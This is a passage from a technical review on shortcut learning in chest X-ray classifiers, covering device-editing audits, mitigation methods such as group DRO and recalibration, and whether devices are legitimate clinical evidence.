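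The researchers then used an image–text model to compare the change in each image with the change in its description, and discarded the edits that matched poorly. This left 628 images according to the paper's text (629 in its table), all with a drain and no pneumothorax. They tested two classifiers, each trained five times. The first was trained on CANDID-PTX, and the second was trained on another dataset, SIIM-ACR, to outline the pneumothorax and the drain as well as classify the image.

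| Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on SIIM-ACR with outlines | 93.7% | 81.7% |

All the edited images count as negative, so accuracy on them is specificity. The first classifier wrongly labeled 82% of them positive, and the second 18%. The real test images include both positive and negative cases, so the first classifier's drop in accuracy from 93.3% to 17.9% reflects both the edit and the change in the mix of cases. Comparing the two classifiers on the edited images avoids this problem.

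The second classifier's 18% also puts a rough upper limit on how many false alarms could come from failed edits. If the editor had often left a visible pneumothorax, this classifier should have detected many of those cases too, although it could miss faint remnants. The two classifiers may also differ in their sensitivity to editing artifacts, but this is unlikely to explain a 64-point gap.

The drain is the most likely cause of the first classifier's false alarms, but the test does not isolate its effect, because the edited images come from treated patients and still show any other tubes, ECG leads or signs of a bedside view. A second edit that removed the drain as well would show whether the false alarms disappeared.

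Pérez-García and colleagues also added pacemakers to radiographs of mostly healthy patients to test networks that outline the lungs. The Dice score fell from 97.4 to 85.0 for a network trained on mostly healthy patients and from 95.5 to 87.3 for one trained on a wider range of patients. In some images, the first network drew the lung border around the pacemaker. Such errors can affect masking experiments that rely on automatic lung outlines, because the outlines can differ between patients with and without a device.

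### Image generators learn the same correlations

The keep mask is necessary because generators learn from the same hospital images as classifiers. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an editor guided only by a text prompt to remove a pneumothorax, it could remove the drain too. Another editor, designed to find the region to edit automatically, often selected the drain along with the pneumothorax or instead of it.

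Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, found a similar association with pacemakers. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to radiographs by turning CheXpert's labels into captions. When they prompted it to remove cardiomegaly, it also removed the pacemaker but kept ECG stickers and tubes. In a patient with both cardiomegaly and effusion, removing the effusion left the pacemaker in place. The model seems to have linked pacemakers with cardiomegaly specifically, which matches the clinical link between them. They show this in example images and do not report how often it happened.

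An edit that shrinks the heart and also removes a pacemaker cannot show which of the two a cardiomegaly classifier relies on, because either change could lower the score. An edit meant to remove only the pacemaker might shrink the heart too, which creates the same problem. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their device classifier only on patients with disease, so that it could not use general signs of disease to recognise a device. This improves the classifier's guidance of the diffusion model, but the diffusion model can still reproduce associations from its own training data.

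In PRISM's device-removal experiment, the original device classifier sometimes still detected a device after PRISM had removed it, but a version retrained with PRISM's images did not. Kumar and colleagues attribute the original error to the correlation between devices and effusion, which is plausible because the effusion was still in the image. But the retrained classifier had learned from images made by the same generator, so it could have come to associate subtle traces of editing with the absence of a device. An evaluation on PRISM's own images would not reveal this.

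Retraining also raised accuracy on real images, from 80% to 88% for effusion and from 87% to 90% for cardiomegaly. These figures cover the whole test set, where devices were common, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for patients without devices.

### How DeCoDEx protects devices

An editor can protect a device without an outline if it has a device detector. DeCoDEx, the method that Fathi and colleagues tested on their skewed effusion data, edits an image until an effusion classifier changes its answer. At each step it follows the gradient of a combined loss:

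$$L=\lambda_c L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_d L_{\text{det}}+\lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ pushes the image towards the opposite effusion result, $L_{\text{det}}$ penalises changes in the device detector's result, and $L_{\text{perc}}$ keeps the patient recognisable. The weights $\lambda$ balance the three terms. If erasing a drain is an easy way to turn an effusion image into a healthy one, $L_{\text{class}}$ favours erasing it and $L_{\text{det}}$ penalises the erasure.

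With the detector, the share of edited images in which the device status stayed the same rose from 76% to 99%, according to the detector itself. The share for which the effusion classifier changed its answer fell from 97% to 89%, apparently because some edits had succeeded only by changing the device.

The version without the detector therefore also provides evidence about the classifier. Its edits were meant to change only the effusion result, but they also changed the device status in about a quarter of the images. On the black-dot dataset, they changed the dot in about three-quarters of the images, consistent with the stratified results. This is evidence about effusion, although the data were deliberately skewed and detector errors could explain some of the changes.

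The protection depends on the accuracy of the detector, which made some errors on real devices. The 99% figure may also be too high because the same detector was used to guide the edits and to evaluate them. An editor can change the pixels a detector relies on so that it still detects the device, even if the device no longer looks intact to a person.

Fathi and colleagues added 600 of the edited images to the training set, but the effect on the ordinary classifier was small. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.3% on effusions without a device and from 84.9% to 85.9% on healthy patients with one. The second group had only 138 test images, so its one-point gain amounts to about one more patient classified correctly.

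### Adding diseases instead of devices

Cooke and colleagues built RoentMod, an editor that adds a disease to a normal radiograph. They used it to test whether adding one finding raised the scores for others in four publicly available models, and it did in all four. In the foundation model ELIXR-B, pneumonia and edema scores rose by 58 to 75 percentile points when RoentMod added other findings. In Ark+, another foundation model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every finding by 20 to 58 points.

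Two radiologists reviewed 800 of the edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% realistic, and the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases for the six findings used in the audit. However, an unrequested enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of images for most prompts and in 92% for edema prompts, so a higher cardiomegaly score in those images would be correct.

Cooke and colleagues reported median changes. Using the median reduces this problem when fewer than half the images gained an enlarged heart, but not for edema. Cooke and colleagues also compared the models' scores with how often the radiologists had seen each finding. The radiologists saw no unedited radiographs, so the 93% has no baseline.

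The audit shows that these models respond to signs of disease in general, but it does not measure reliance on devices. RoentMod's edits were not intended to add or remove devices. Its generator was trained on hospital images in which sick patients often have tubes, so the edits could have added tubes unintentionally, which could have raised several scores at once. The readers labelled eight diseases and could describe other abnormalities in notes, but the main text gives no count of added devices.

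Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones to reduce the reliance they had found. Its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than an existing NIH-trained model's in internal tests, and 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings in external tests. The two models had different training splits, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the synthetic images.

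In the edited-image test, the new model responded much less to unrelated findings. But it tended to underestimate one finding when another was present, because each synthetic image had only one added finding. That would be a serious weakness in intensive care, where patients often have several findings at once.

### Changing the view in effusion images

In another audit, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers use the X-ray view as a shortcut for effusion. They trained ten effusion models on data with increasing correlation between the view and the finding. Then they used a generator called RadCF to switch each patient's image between the front-to-back and back-to-front views, and counted how often the effusion prediction changed.

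The prediction changed for 11% of images when there was no correlation and for 47% at the highest level of correlation. More biased models changed their predictions more often, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfectly consistent order. On real images, the AUROC of all ten models stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so a developer would not have recognised the most biased ones from this range alone.

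The 11% is a share of images and the 0.12 that remained in the balanced pacemaker experiment is an average change in probability, but in both cases a model with no artificial reason to use the feature still responded to the edit. Changing the view is also a much larger edit than removing a device. After RadCF changed the view, a separate effusion classifier agreed with the original effusion status in 73% of images, compared with 81% after it changed sex and 83% after it changed age. Some of the difference may come from using a different classifier for each view, but the edits may also have altered the effusion.

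Xing and colleagues then added view-flipped copies of the images to the biased training data. With the strongest bias, this reduced the rate at which predictions changed from 59.3% to 11.5%, close to the level without bias. The 59.3% is higher than the 47% in the detection experiment, and they do not explain the difference in the main text. Neither duplicating images of the rarer combinations of view and effusion nor applying ordinary changes such as cropping and rotation kept reliance on the view near the unbiased level at every degree of bias.

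The same generator produced the added training images and the test images. The retrained model could therefore have learned to ignore the generator's way of changing the view while still responding to real differences between views. Comparing its performance on balanced sets of real images would help rule this out.

RadCF can also remove devices. On BRAX, a Brazilian dataset with device labels, a device classifier's output matched the intended result in 73% of edits. Some of the mismatches may be the classifier's errors, because its AUROC on real images was 0.94 for front-to-back views but 0.74 for back-to-front ones. Xing and colleagues did not use these edits to test whether effusion models rely on devices, so their evidence on reliance covers only the view.

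### What a convincing edit needs

A tester who finds that removing a device lowers a score has to show that the device caused the change. Several checks make the other explanations less likely:

- **Confirm that the device has changed.** The classifier that guided the edit is a poor judge, since the guidance can stop as soon as its answer flips, even if the device is still visible. A radiologist and a separate detector should both check. One detector is not enough for an exact success rate. When Xing and colleagues gave the same edited images to six effusion classifiers, the measured rate of successful effusion edits ranged from 32% to 47%.
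- **Confirm that the finding has not.** Radiologists should compare the images without knowing which were edited, with real radiographs mixed in. For cardiomegaly, the tester can also measure the width of the heart relative to the chest before and after. For a drain, the reader needs to check the pleural air or fluid next to it.
- **Measure what editing does by itself.** The tester can pass the image through the generator without requesting a change. In PRISM this had almost no effect on the classifier's outputs. That is reassuring about the generator's general accuracy, but requesting a change can have further side effects, so the test also needs edits of a similar size that leave the device alone.
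- **Test classifiers whose reliance is known in advance.** The effect should be near zero after balanced training and grow with the skew, as it did for pacemakers, drains and the view. A large effect in the balanced classifier suggests a problem with the edit.
- **Report signed changes for removal and addition separately, in patients with and without the finding.** If editing noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 in predicted probability, a tester needs about 220 images to estimate an average change to within 0.02 either way at 95% confidence. A rise in patients without the finding predicts false alarms, and a fall after removal in patients with it predicts missed cases. The tester should also check how many scores cross the classifier's threshold.
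- **Edit one type of device at a time.** An editor that removes "support devices" may delete a pacemaker, a drain and ECG leads together, and the change in score cannot then show which one mattered.

None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. The pacemaker and drain tests come closest, because they varied the skew and reported signed changes in both directions. No published test appears to add or remove a device and measure the change in the edema or pneumonia score.

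## Which training methods reduce reliance on devices?

Methods for reducing reliance on devices need either device labels for the training images, information about where the disease and the device are, or a related task or small dataset in which the device does not predict the finding. The clearest results are for chest drains and pneumothorax, with one for devices in general and effusion. All come from deliberately skewed data, and no published study appears to have tested a method on real devices at a second hospital.

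### Why a better classifier can have a lower AUROC

The hypothetical classifier from the explanation of stratified evaluation scored patients 1 point higher if they had the disease and 1.5 points higher if they had a device. Suppose a training method removes the 1.5 points for having a device and changes nothing else, and the developer lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5, midway between the new average scores of healthy and sick patients.

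| Patients | Classified as positive, before | Classified as positive, after |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, device | 84% | 69% |
| Sick, no device | 31% | 69% |
| Healthy, device | 50% | 31% |
| Healthy, no device | 7% | 31% |

In the original population, where 90% of sick and 10% of healthy patients have a device, the method lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76, sensitivity from 79% to 69% and specificity from 89% to 69%. A developer who looked only at these figures would reject the method, even though it more than doubles the share of untreated patients that the classifier detects. It also causes more false alarms among healthy patients without devices, and whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the device is legitimate evidence in that setting.

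A fall in overall AUROC can also mean that training destroyed information about the disease. The AUROC within each device group helps distinguish this from the loss of a shortcut. Here it stayed at 0.76. If a method also lowers the within-group AUROC, it has probably removed more than the shortcut.

### Reweighting and resampling

If every training image has a device label, the developer can give more weight to the rare combinations of finding and device. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, use the weight

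$$u(y,v)=\frac{P(Y=y)\,P(V=v)}{P(Y=y,\,V=v)}$$

where $y$ is the finding label and $v$ the device label. The numerator is the share of images that a group would have if the finding and the device were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually has. For the four groups in the effusion example, the weights are:

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, device | 2,600 | 0.49 | 1,266 |
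| Effusion, no device | 260 | 6.13 | 1,594 |
| Healthy, device | 350 | 4.81 | 1,684 |
| Healthy, no device | 3,456 | 0.61 | 2,122 |

After weighting, 43% of the images with a device and 43% of those without one show effusion, so a network can no longer lower its loss by recognising the device alone.

Resampling achieves the same balance by repeating rare images or discarding common ones. Discarding images until each class had equal numbers with and without a device would leave 520 effusions and 700 healthy patients, or 18% of the data.

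Weighting keeps every image but makes training noisier. If losses vary about equally in all four groups, the weighted average is as variable as an average over 2,240 equally weighted images, a third of the actual number. Label errors also matter more. A treated effusion whose device label is wrong gets a weight of 6.13 instead of 0.49 and counts in training as an effusion without a device. If a combination of finding and device is missing entirely, for example because every patient with cardiomegaly has a pacemaker, no weight can balance the data.

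### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the highest average loss in any group:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss.

The effusion example shows why minimizing worst-group loss discourages the shortcut. A network that outputs 88% for every image with a device and 7% for every other image has an average loss of 0.30, but its loss on its worst group, effusions without a device, is 2.66. A network that outputs 50% for every image has a loss of 0.69 in all four groups, so its worst-group loss is lower, even though its average loss is higher and its output gives no information about effusion.

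Kumar and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on this effusion subset. The group DRO classifier did better on effusions without a device and on healthy patients with one, and about as well on the two large groups. The team held out a fifth of the images for testing, so the small groups had only about 52 and 70 test images.

They then trained a generator to change each image until the classifier gave the opposite answer. A separate device detector, $d$, scored the original image $x$ and the edited image $x_{cf}$, and the difference gave what they call the latching score:

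$$|d(x)-d(x_{cf})|$$

A high score means that reversing the classification also changed the device. The average score was 0.76 with ordinary training and 0.22 with group DRO. This drop is direct evidence that a training method can reduce reliance on real devices in effusion classification.

The individual scores are less reliable than the difference between them. The detector's AUROC for real devices was only 0.82. The generator also had to make its "healthy" images resemble real healthy ones, most of which had no device, and this favored removing devices whichever classifier was used.

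Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on pneumonia images after adding a black dot to most of the sick patients' radiographs. The latching score fell from 0.80 to 0.12. Because the dot was artificial, this result does not show whether group DRO would stop a pneumonia classifier from using breathing tubes.

Group DRO needs the same labels as weighting and depends even more on the smallest group. The training set had only about 180 effusions without a device. A large network could memorise them, which would bring their training loss close to zero without improving predictions for new patients.

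### Penalising device information inside the network

Makar and colleagues combine their weights with a penalty on the network's internal representation, $\phi(x)$:

$$\min_{h,\phi}\;\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\!\left(P^{u}_{\phi\mid v=0},\,P^{u}_{\phi\mid v=1}\right)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the errors of the final classifier $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the weighted distribution of the representation for images without the device to that for images with it, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

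Without the weights, the penalty would push the network to discard information about effusion. If 88% of the images with a device show an effusion and 7% of the others do, a representation that captures effusion has to differ between the two groups, and the penalty discourages that difference. Weighting makes effusion equally common in both groups, so the network can represent effusion and still keep the penalty low.

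Another approach penalizes differences between the representations of images with and without the device, separately for patients with and without the finding. This makes the representation independent of the device given the finding. Makar and colleagues tested this version as a baseline and found it less accurate than their own method. They suspect that each training batch contains too few images of each combination of device and finding to estimate the penalty well.

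For a linear classifier, a discrepancy of at most $\tau$ provably limits the weight on the device direction to $\tau/\lVert\Delta\rVert$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the average inputs with and without the device. The limit is tighter for more conspicuous devices because they make $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ larger.

In one radiograph experiment, researchers used sex as the shortcut for pneumonia. They selected CheXpert images so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, then tested each method on images with the same skew and on images in which pneumonia was equally common in both sexes.

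| Training method | AUROC, same skew | AUROC, no skew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty within sick and healthy patients | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The ordinary network did poorly even with the same skew, where recognising sex should have helped it. Its AUROC varied over the five runs, with a standard error of 0.06, so unstable training may explain some of the difference. The gain over weighting alone, from 0.69 to 0.75, is a fairer estimate of what the penalty adds.

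None of this work tests a device, and drains do not fit the method's assumptions well. The theory assumes that neither the shortcut nor the finding causes the other, but doctors insert a drain because of a pneumothorax or effusion, and the drain then shrinks it. A penalty may still work in such cases, though the proofs do not guarantee it.

### Correcting the scores

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, work on the classifier's output and test their methods on real drains. One method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

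$$L_{\text{CSM}}=\tfrac12\,\sigma_G\big(E[R\mid G,\,Y=1]\big)+\tfrac12\,\sigma_G\big(E[R\mid G,\,Y=0]\big)$$

$R$ is the predicted probability, $G$ is drain status, and $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation across the two drain groups. The penalty is zero when sick patients have the same average predicted probability with and without a drain, and healthy patients do too.

Their other method leaves the trained network alone and recalibrates its scores separately for each group. A well-calibrated network gives higher probabilities to the group in which disease was more common during training. The correction is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. If the share of sick patients in a group is $\pi_g$ and the common prevalence is $\pi^*$, a score $r$ becomes $r'$, where

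$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{\pi^*}{1-\pi^*}$$

In the effusion example, adjusting both groups to a prevalence of 50% changes the scores considerably. A score of 30% for a patient without a device rises to 85%, because 30% is high for a group in which only 7% have an effusion. A score of 80% for a patient with a device falls to 35%, because 88% of that group have an effusion.

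Kina and Petersen trained networks on CheXpert data in which 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without pneumothorax. The test set had 25 images for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status. An ordinary network distinguished pneumothorax patients with a drain from patients with neither pneumothorax nor drain with an AUROC of 0.995. Its AUROC was only 0.23, far worse than chance, for distinguishing pneumothorax patients without a drain from patients who had only a drain. Recalibration brought both AUROCs to 0.73.

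Recalibration normally preserves the order of scores within a group. The network must therefore have already learned useful signs of pneumothorax, but the effect of the drain had outweighed them. This is also a real example of the trade-off described above, since predictions become less accurate for patients who follow the usual pattern and more accurate for the others.

Kina and Petersen used the harmonic mean to choose settings and compare methods because it penalizes a low score more than a simple average does. The ordinary network's scores of 0.995 and 0.23 have an average of 0.61 but a harmonic mean of 0.37. The harmonic mean was 0.73 after recalibration and 0.56 for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer on a small balanced set. The recalibrated network also did better than Just Train Twice, which needs no device labels for training because it gives extra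 weight to the images that a first network misclassified.

With 25 images in each group, an AUROC of 0.73 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.87. Another weakness is that the drain labels came from a detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, and the researchers kept only the images with its most confident predictions. Those drains were probably unusually easy to see, which would strengthen the shortcut. However, recalibration also did best on the SIIM-ACR dataset, where the drain labels came from another research group.

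Recalibration takes little compute and works with networks that the developer cannot retrain, but the hospital needs a device label for every new patient. Errors in these labels can be serious. If a detector mistook an ECG lead for a device in the patient who scored 30%, the recalibrated score would be about 5% instead of 85%.

### Starting from a cleaner task

The methods above require device labels for the finding the classifier has to detect. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by training most of the network on a different finding. The study included 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. Clinicians determined their diagnoses by reviewing the charts and radiographs.

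To create a shortcut, they selected the training patients so that everyone with heart failure had a certain attribute, such as a pacemaker or an age of at least 63, and nobody else did. In the 111 test patients, the attribute and heart failure were unrelated. Their method has two steps:

1. Train the whole network to detect pneumonia in patients for whom the attribute does not predict pneumonia.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which has about 1,000 weights, and train that layer to detect heart failure on the skewed data.

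The last layer can use only the features it receives, so if representing pacemakers did not help with the pneumonia task, the last layer should have little information about them. The table gives AUROCs for heart failure, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Training | Age as the shortcut | Pacemaker as the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, starting from a network trained on photographs | 0.66 (0.54–0.77) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
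| All layers, after pretraining on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | 0.71 (0.59–0.82) | 0.81 (0.70–0.89) |
| Last layer only, after the same pretraining | 0.78 (0.67–0.87) | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) |
| Last layer only, after pretraining and the pneumonia task | 0.84 (0.73–0.92) | 0.86 (0.78–0.92) |

The pacemaker gain is weaker evidence that shortcut use fell than the age gain, although it looks larger. Most of it came from pretraining on large radiograph datasets, after which every layer could still learn to use the pacemaker. Jabbour and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from removing the pacemaker skew from the training data (p = 0.70). Only about 5% of the 757 training patients in this experiment had heart failure, so the original 0.55 may simply reflect too few examples.

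The pretraining labels also included "support devices", so the network had learned to detect devices before it was trained on the pneumonia task. The test set had too few pacemakers for the researchers to measure how strongly the final heart failure score predicted them. They could measure this for age, where the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.73, so the method reduced reliance on age but did not eliminate it.

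Jabbour and colleagues ran a more controlled test with an artificial shortcut, blurring the images slightly more or less depending on the diagnosis. For the most easily recognised blur, their method raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69, compared with 0.82 when the training data had no such link between blur and diagnosis. Most of the gain disappeared when the blur was also strongly linked to pneumonia in the first step of the method.

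The right first task therefore depends on the device. Pneumonia may be a suitable first task for reducing reliance on pacemakers, but it would be a poor choice for breathing tubes because patients with severe pneumonia often need them. The first task must also share visible features with the second. Heart failure can produce both edema and an enlarged heart, but these experiments did not test either finding separately.

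### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, use clean images of the same finding instead of a different finding. They fine-tune a "teacher" network on a small subset chosen by hand to be free of the shortcut, then train a "student" network on the full skewed dataset. Small classifiers attached to the internal layers turn each layer's output into a class probability. In simplified form, the student's loss is

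$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{l}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_l^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_l^{\text{student}}\right)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the standard cross-entropy loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the teacher and student give the same probabilities at layer $l$. The loss rises if a drain leads the student to give pneumothorax a high probability where the teacher gives it an intermediate one. Matching several layers helps because localised shortcuts and diffuse ones affect different depths of the network.

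Boland and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary training, image augmentation and methods that use group labels. In many cases the student network performed almost as well as one trained on unbiased data, even on test images from outside the training distribution. The shortcuts in their CheXpert experiments were synthetic, so the results do not show that the method works for drains or tubes.

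The method is practical because only the teacher's images need to be checked for devices. In the effusion example, the teacher could train on the balanced set of 1,220 images and the student on all 6,666. Boland and colleagues also found that a small teacher can guide a larger student, which helps because a large teacher would overfit so few images. But the teacher's training set may include very few small or unusual effusions, and the penalty pushes the student to match the teacher's uncertain predictions on them.

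### Showing the network where to look

Unlike ordinary labels, lesion outlines show a network where the disease is. Saab and colleagues' method uses boxes or outlines to encourage a pneumothorax classifier to base its prediction on the diseased area. In Kina and Petersen's SIIM-ACR experiment, recalibrating an ordinary network worked better than this method. On Pérez-García and colleagues' edited images, however, the classifier trained with outlines of pneumothoraces and drains had far fewer false alarms than the one trained without them, although the two were trained on different data.

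Outlining the disease excludes devices better for some findings than for others. A drain lies in the same space as the pneumothorax or effusion it treats, so an outline of the disease can include part of the drain. Pacemaker leads end inside the heart, so an outline of the heart for cardiomegaly includes part of the leads. Edema can spread through both lungs, and its outline would then contain most of the lines and tubes that cross them.

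*DARC* (2026) uses outlines of the devices. Its dataset, CheXconf, has masks for 40,213 objects in 10,000 NIH radiographs, including pacemakers, drainage tubes, central lines and ECG electrodes. A segmentation model finds these objects in new images, and the classifier summarises the features inside their masks. It uses this summary to adjust the features $f$ of the whole image:

$$f'=(1+\gamma)\odot f+\beta$$

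The adjustments $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the devices found, so they could in principle cancel the devices' effect on the score. They could still raise the score when a tube is present, because the network learns them from labels that correlate with devices. *DARC* adds further loss terms to counter the bias, and a separate part of the network processes small patches around six anatomical landmarks.

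The two added loss terms raised the average AUROC on the NIH images from 0.834 to 0.857. This gain could come from better disease detection or better use of devices, since either raises overall AUROC. *DARC* tests reliance more directly by inserting synthetic objects into negative images, such as a central line into images without infiltration and sternal wires into images without atelectasis. In plots of the network's internal representations, the altered images stayed close to the unaltered negatives, whereas in an ordinary network they fell among the positives. The plots suggest that the method works as intended but do not show how much the predictions changed.

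### Removing devices from the image

A device mask can also guide inpainting, which replaces the device pixels before the classifier receives the image. *PCXR-Copilot* does this for radiographs of children in intensive care. Across 1,000 radiographs, it reduced the average brightness difference between devices and nearby tissue from 29.3 to 9.6 grey levels on a 255-level scale. Traces of the devices remained in some images, especially where the mask missed thin lines, where devices overlapped, or near the strong edges of the structures between the lungs.

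*PCXR-Copilot* reports the only direct result on edema among these methods, but for an index rather than a trained classifier. The index is the average whiteness of the lungs after removing ribs and devices from the image. Its rank correlation with the share of the lung covered by devices was 0.126 with the devices left in and 0.049 with them removed. Some correlation could be genuine, since sicker children may have both more edema and more devices, so the ideal correlation is not necessarily zero.

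Inpainting can leave a smooth streak or a faint outline in a suppressed image, so a network might still learn to detect where a device had been. If most images of sick patients have these traces and most images of healthy patients do not, the network can use the traces as a new shortcut. Developers could reduce this risk by inpainting similar shapes in images without devices. *PCXR-Copilot* did not test suppression for training classifiers, so it is unknown whether the method would help with edema or any other finding.

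### Adding edited images

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training image with the device removed or inserted and the finding label unchanged. If the edits were perfect, the effusion example would have 2,860 effusion images with a device and 2,860 without. Weng and colleagues built an editor that can make such copies of pacemaker and drain images, but they used it to detect shortcuts rather than to train a better classifier.

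Training on edited images has had mixed results. Fathi and colleagues added 600 such images, which improved accuracy on effusions without a device by only about a point. Training on view-flipped copies greatly reduced reliance on the X-ray view, and training on RoentMod's synthetic images reduced responses to unrelated findings, but neither experiment targeted devices.

Even if the editing were perfect, the copies would differ from images of untreated patients, because most of the new effusions without a device would come from patients who had one. If doctors mainly treat large effusions, the augmented data would still contain few small effusions without a device, and the classifier could keep missing them.

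### Tests on real devices and at other hospitals

| Method | Tests on real devices | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Devices and effusion | Black dot and pneumonia |
| Weights with a representation penalty | None | Sex and pneumonia |
| Score matching and recalibration | Drains and pneumothorax | None |
| Cleaner source task | Pacemakers and heart failure | Patient characteristics, image blur |
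| Specialist teacher | None | Synthetic shortcuts |
| Device masks in the classifier | Average AUROC only | Inserted devices and markers |
| Device suppression | Edema index, no classifier | None |
| Edited training images | Devices and effusion | X-ray view, added findings |

Kina and Petersen used two datasets but trained and tested on each one separately, so their results do not show whether a correction learned at one hospital works at another. Jabbour and colleagues pretrained on radiographs from Boston and Stanford but trained and tested their heart failure models on Michigan patients.

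*PCXR-Copilot* applied its edema index to 648 adult radiographs from another hospital, taken from MIMIC-CXR. The index separated severe edema from no edema with an AUROC of 0.68. This shows that lung whiteness carries some information about edema in adults, but the comparison did not measure how much suppressing devices contributed to this result.

A classifier trained with one of these methods could still fail at a new hospital that uses different tubes or has a different mix of patients. Testers there would need device labels and separate results for patients with and without devices, because a classifier that relies on devices could again have a higher overall AUROC.

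## When is a device legitimate clinical evidence?

A device can be good evidence of disease and still be a shortcut. If doctors at a hospital drain most large effusions, patients there with a chest drain are more likely than other patients to have an effusion, so a classifier that uses the drain will be right more often at that hospital. Whether the classifier should use the drain depends on what the score is for and what the person reading it already knows.

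### The case for using devices

The likelihood ratio measures how strong evidence is. For a device, it is the share of patients with the finding who have the device, divided by the share of patients without the finding who have it. Multiplying the odds of the finding before seeing the device by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. In Kumar and colleagues' effusion subset, 91% of patients with an effusion had a device, against 9% of the healthy patients, so the ratio is about 10.

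That subset exaggerates the link between drains and pneumothorax. In the CheXpert sample that Olesen and colleagues labelled by hand, a drain multiplied the odds of pneumothorax by only about 2.2 in men and 3.4 in women. A drain would therefore raise a 10% probability of pneumothorax to about 20% in a man and 27% in a woman, an increase that few doctors would ignore.

Ignoring devices can also make the predicted probabilities wrong. The recalibration that Kina and Petersen tested would turn a score of 80% into 35% for a patient with a device in the effusion subset. The 35% is right for a population in which effusion is equally common with and without a device. But if the original classifier was well calibrated and the original pattern continues at a hospital, about 80% of the patients with an original score of 80% would have an effusion there, so reporting 35% would mislead their doctors.

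### What clinical history does for radiologists

Radiologists see the devices on the image and usually know something about the patient, so a classifier limited to the lungs would have less information than they do. Most studies find that clinical history makes radiologists more accurate. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. In one of these, Song and colleagues (1992) had eight readers interpret 109 radiographs of various kinds, and their average AUROC rose from 0.75 without history to 0.84 with it.

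The evidence for chest radiographs is mixed. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) had five readers interpret 247 chest radiographs with and without history and found no significant difference for any abnormality, including pneumothorax. Doubilet and Herman (1981) found that a suggestive history raised the share of abnormalities detected from 38% to 84%, but they used only seven cases, and the history had suggested all nine false positives. The studies in the review had a median quality score of 4 out of 9.

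The timing of the history also matters. Berbaum and colleagues (1994) showed nine readers 64 radiographs of children's chests and abdomens. Accuracy was 0.675 without history, 0.745 when the history came before the image and 0.693 when it came afterwards. The last figure was not a significant improvement over having no history, so the history seems to have helped mainly by guiding the readers' search. A drain can similarly help a radiologist by prompting a closer look at the lung's edge for remaining air. A classifier, however, may raise its pneumothorax score because of the drain without using any visible sign of air.

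A larger and more recent experiment also found that clinical history helps radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest radiographs from 324 Stanford patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw predictions from the CheXpert model. The history improved diagnosis on average, but the model's predictions did not, even though the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

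Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists, who had also seen the history. Some of the improvement could therefore come from expectations that the participants and specialists shared. The benefit may also depend on the reader's experience. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (2022), two experienced radiologists gained less from clinical information than the one resident did, but three readers are too few to establish a pattern.

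None of these studies tested devices separately from the rest of the history. They support giving clinical context to the person making the diagnosis, but they do not establish whether a classifier should also include that context in its score.

### How treatment links the device to the disease

The main objection to using devices is that treatment usually follows a diagnosis. The causal paths are easiest to see if the disease before treatment is separate from the disease at the time of the radiograph:

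$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{earlier disease} \rightarrow \text{diagnosis} \rightarrow \text{device} \rightarrow \text{image}\\
&\text{earlier disease} \rightarrow \text{current disease} \rightarrow \text{image}\\
&\text{device} \rightarrow \text{current disease}
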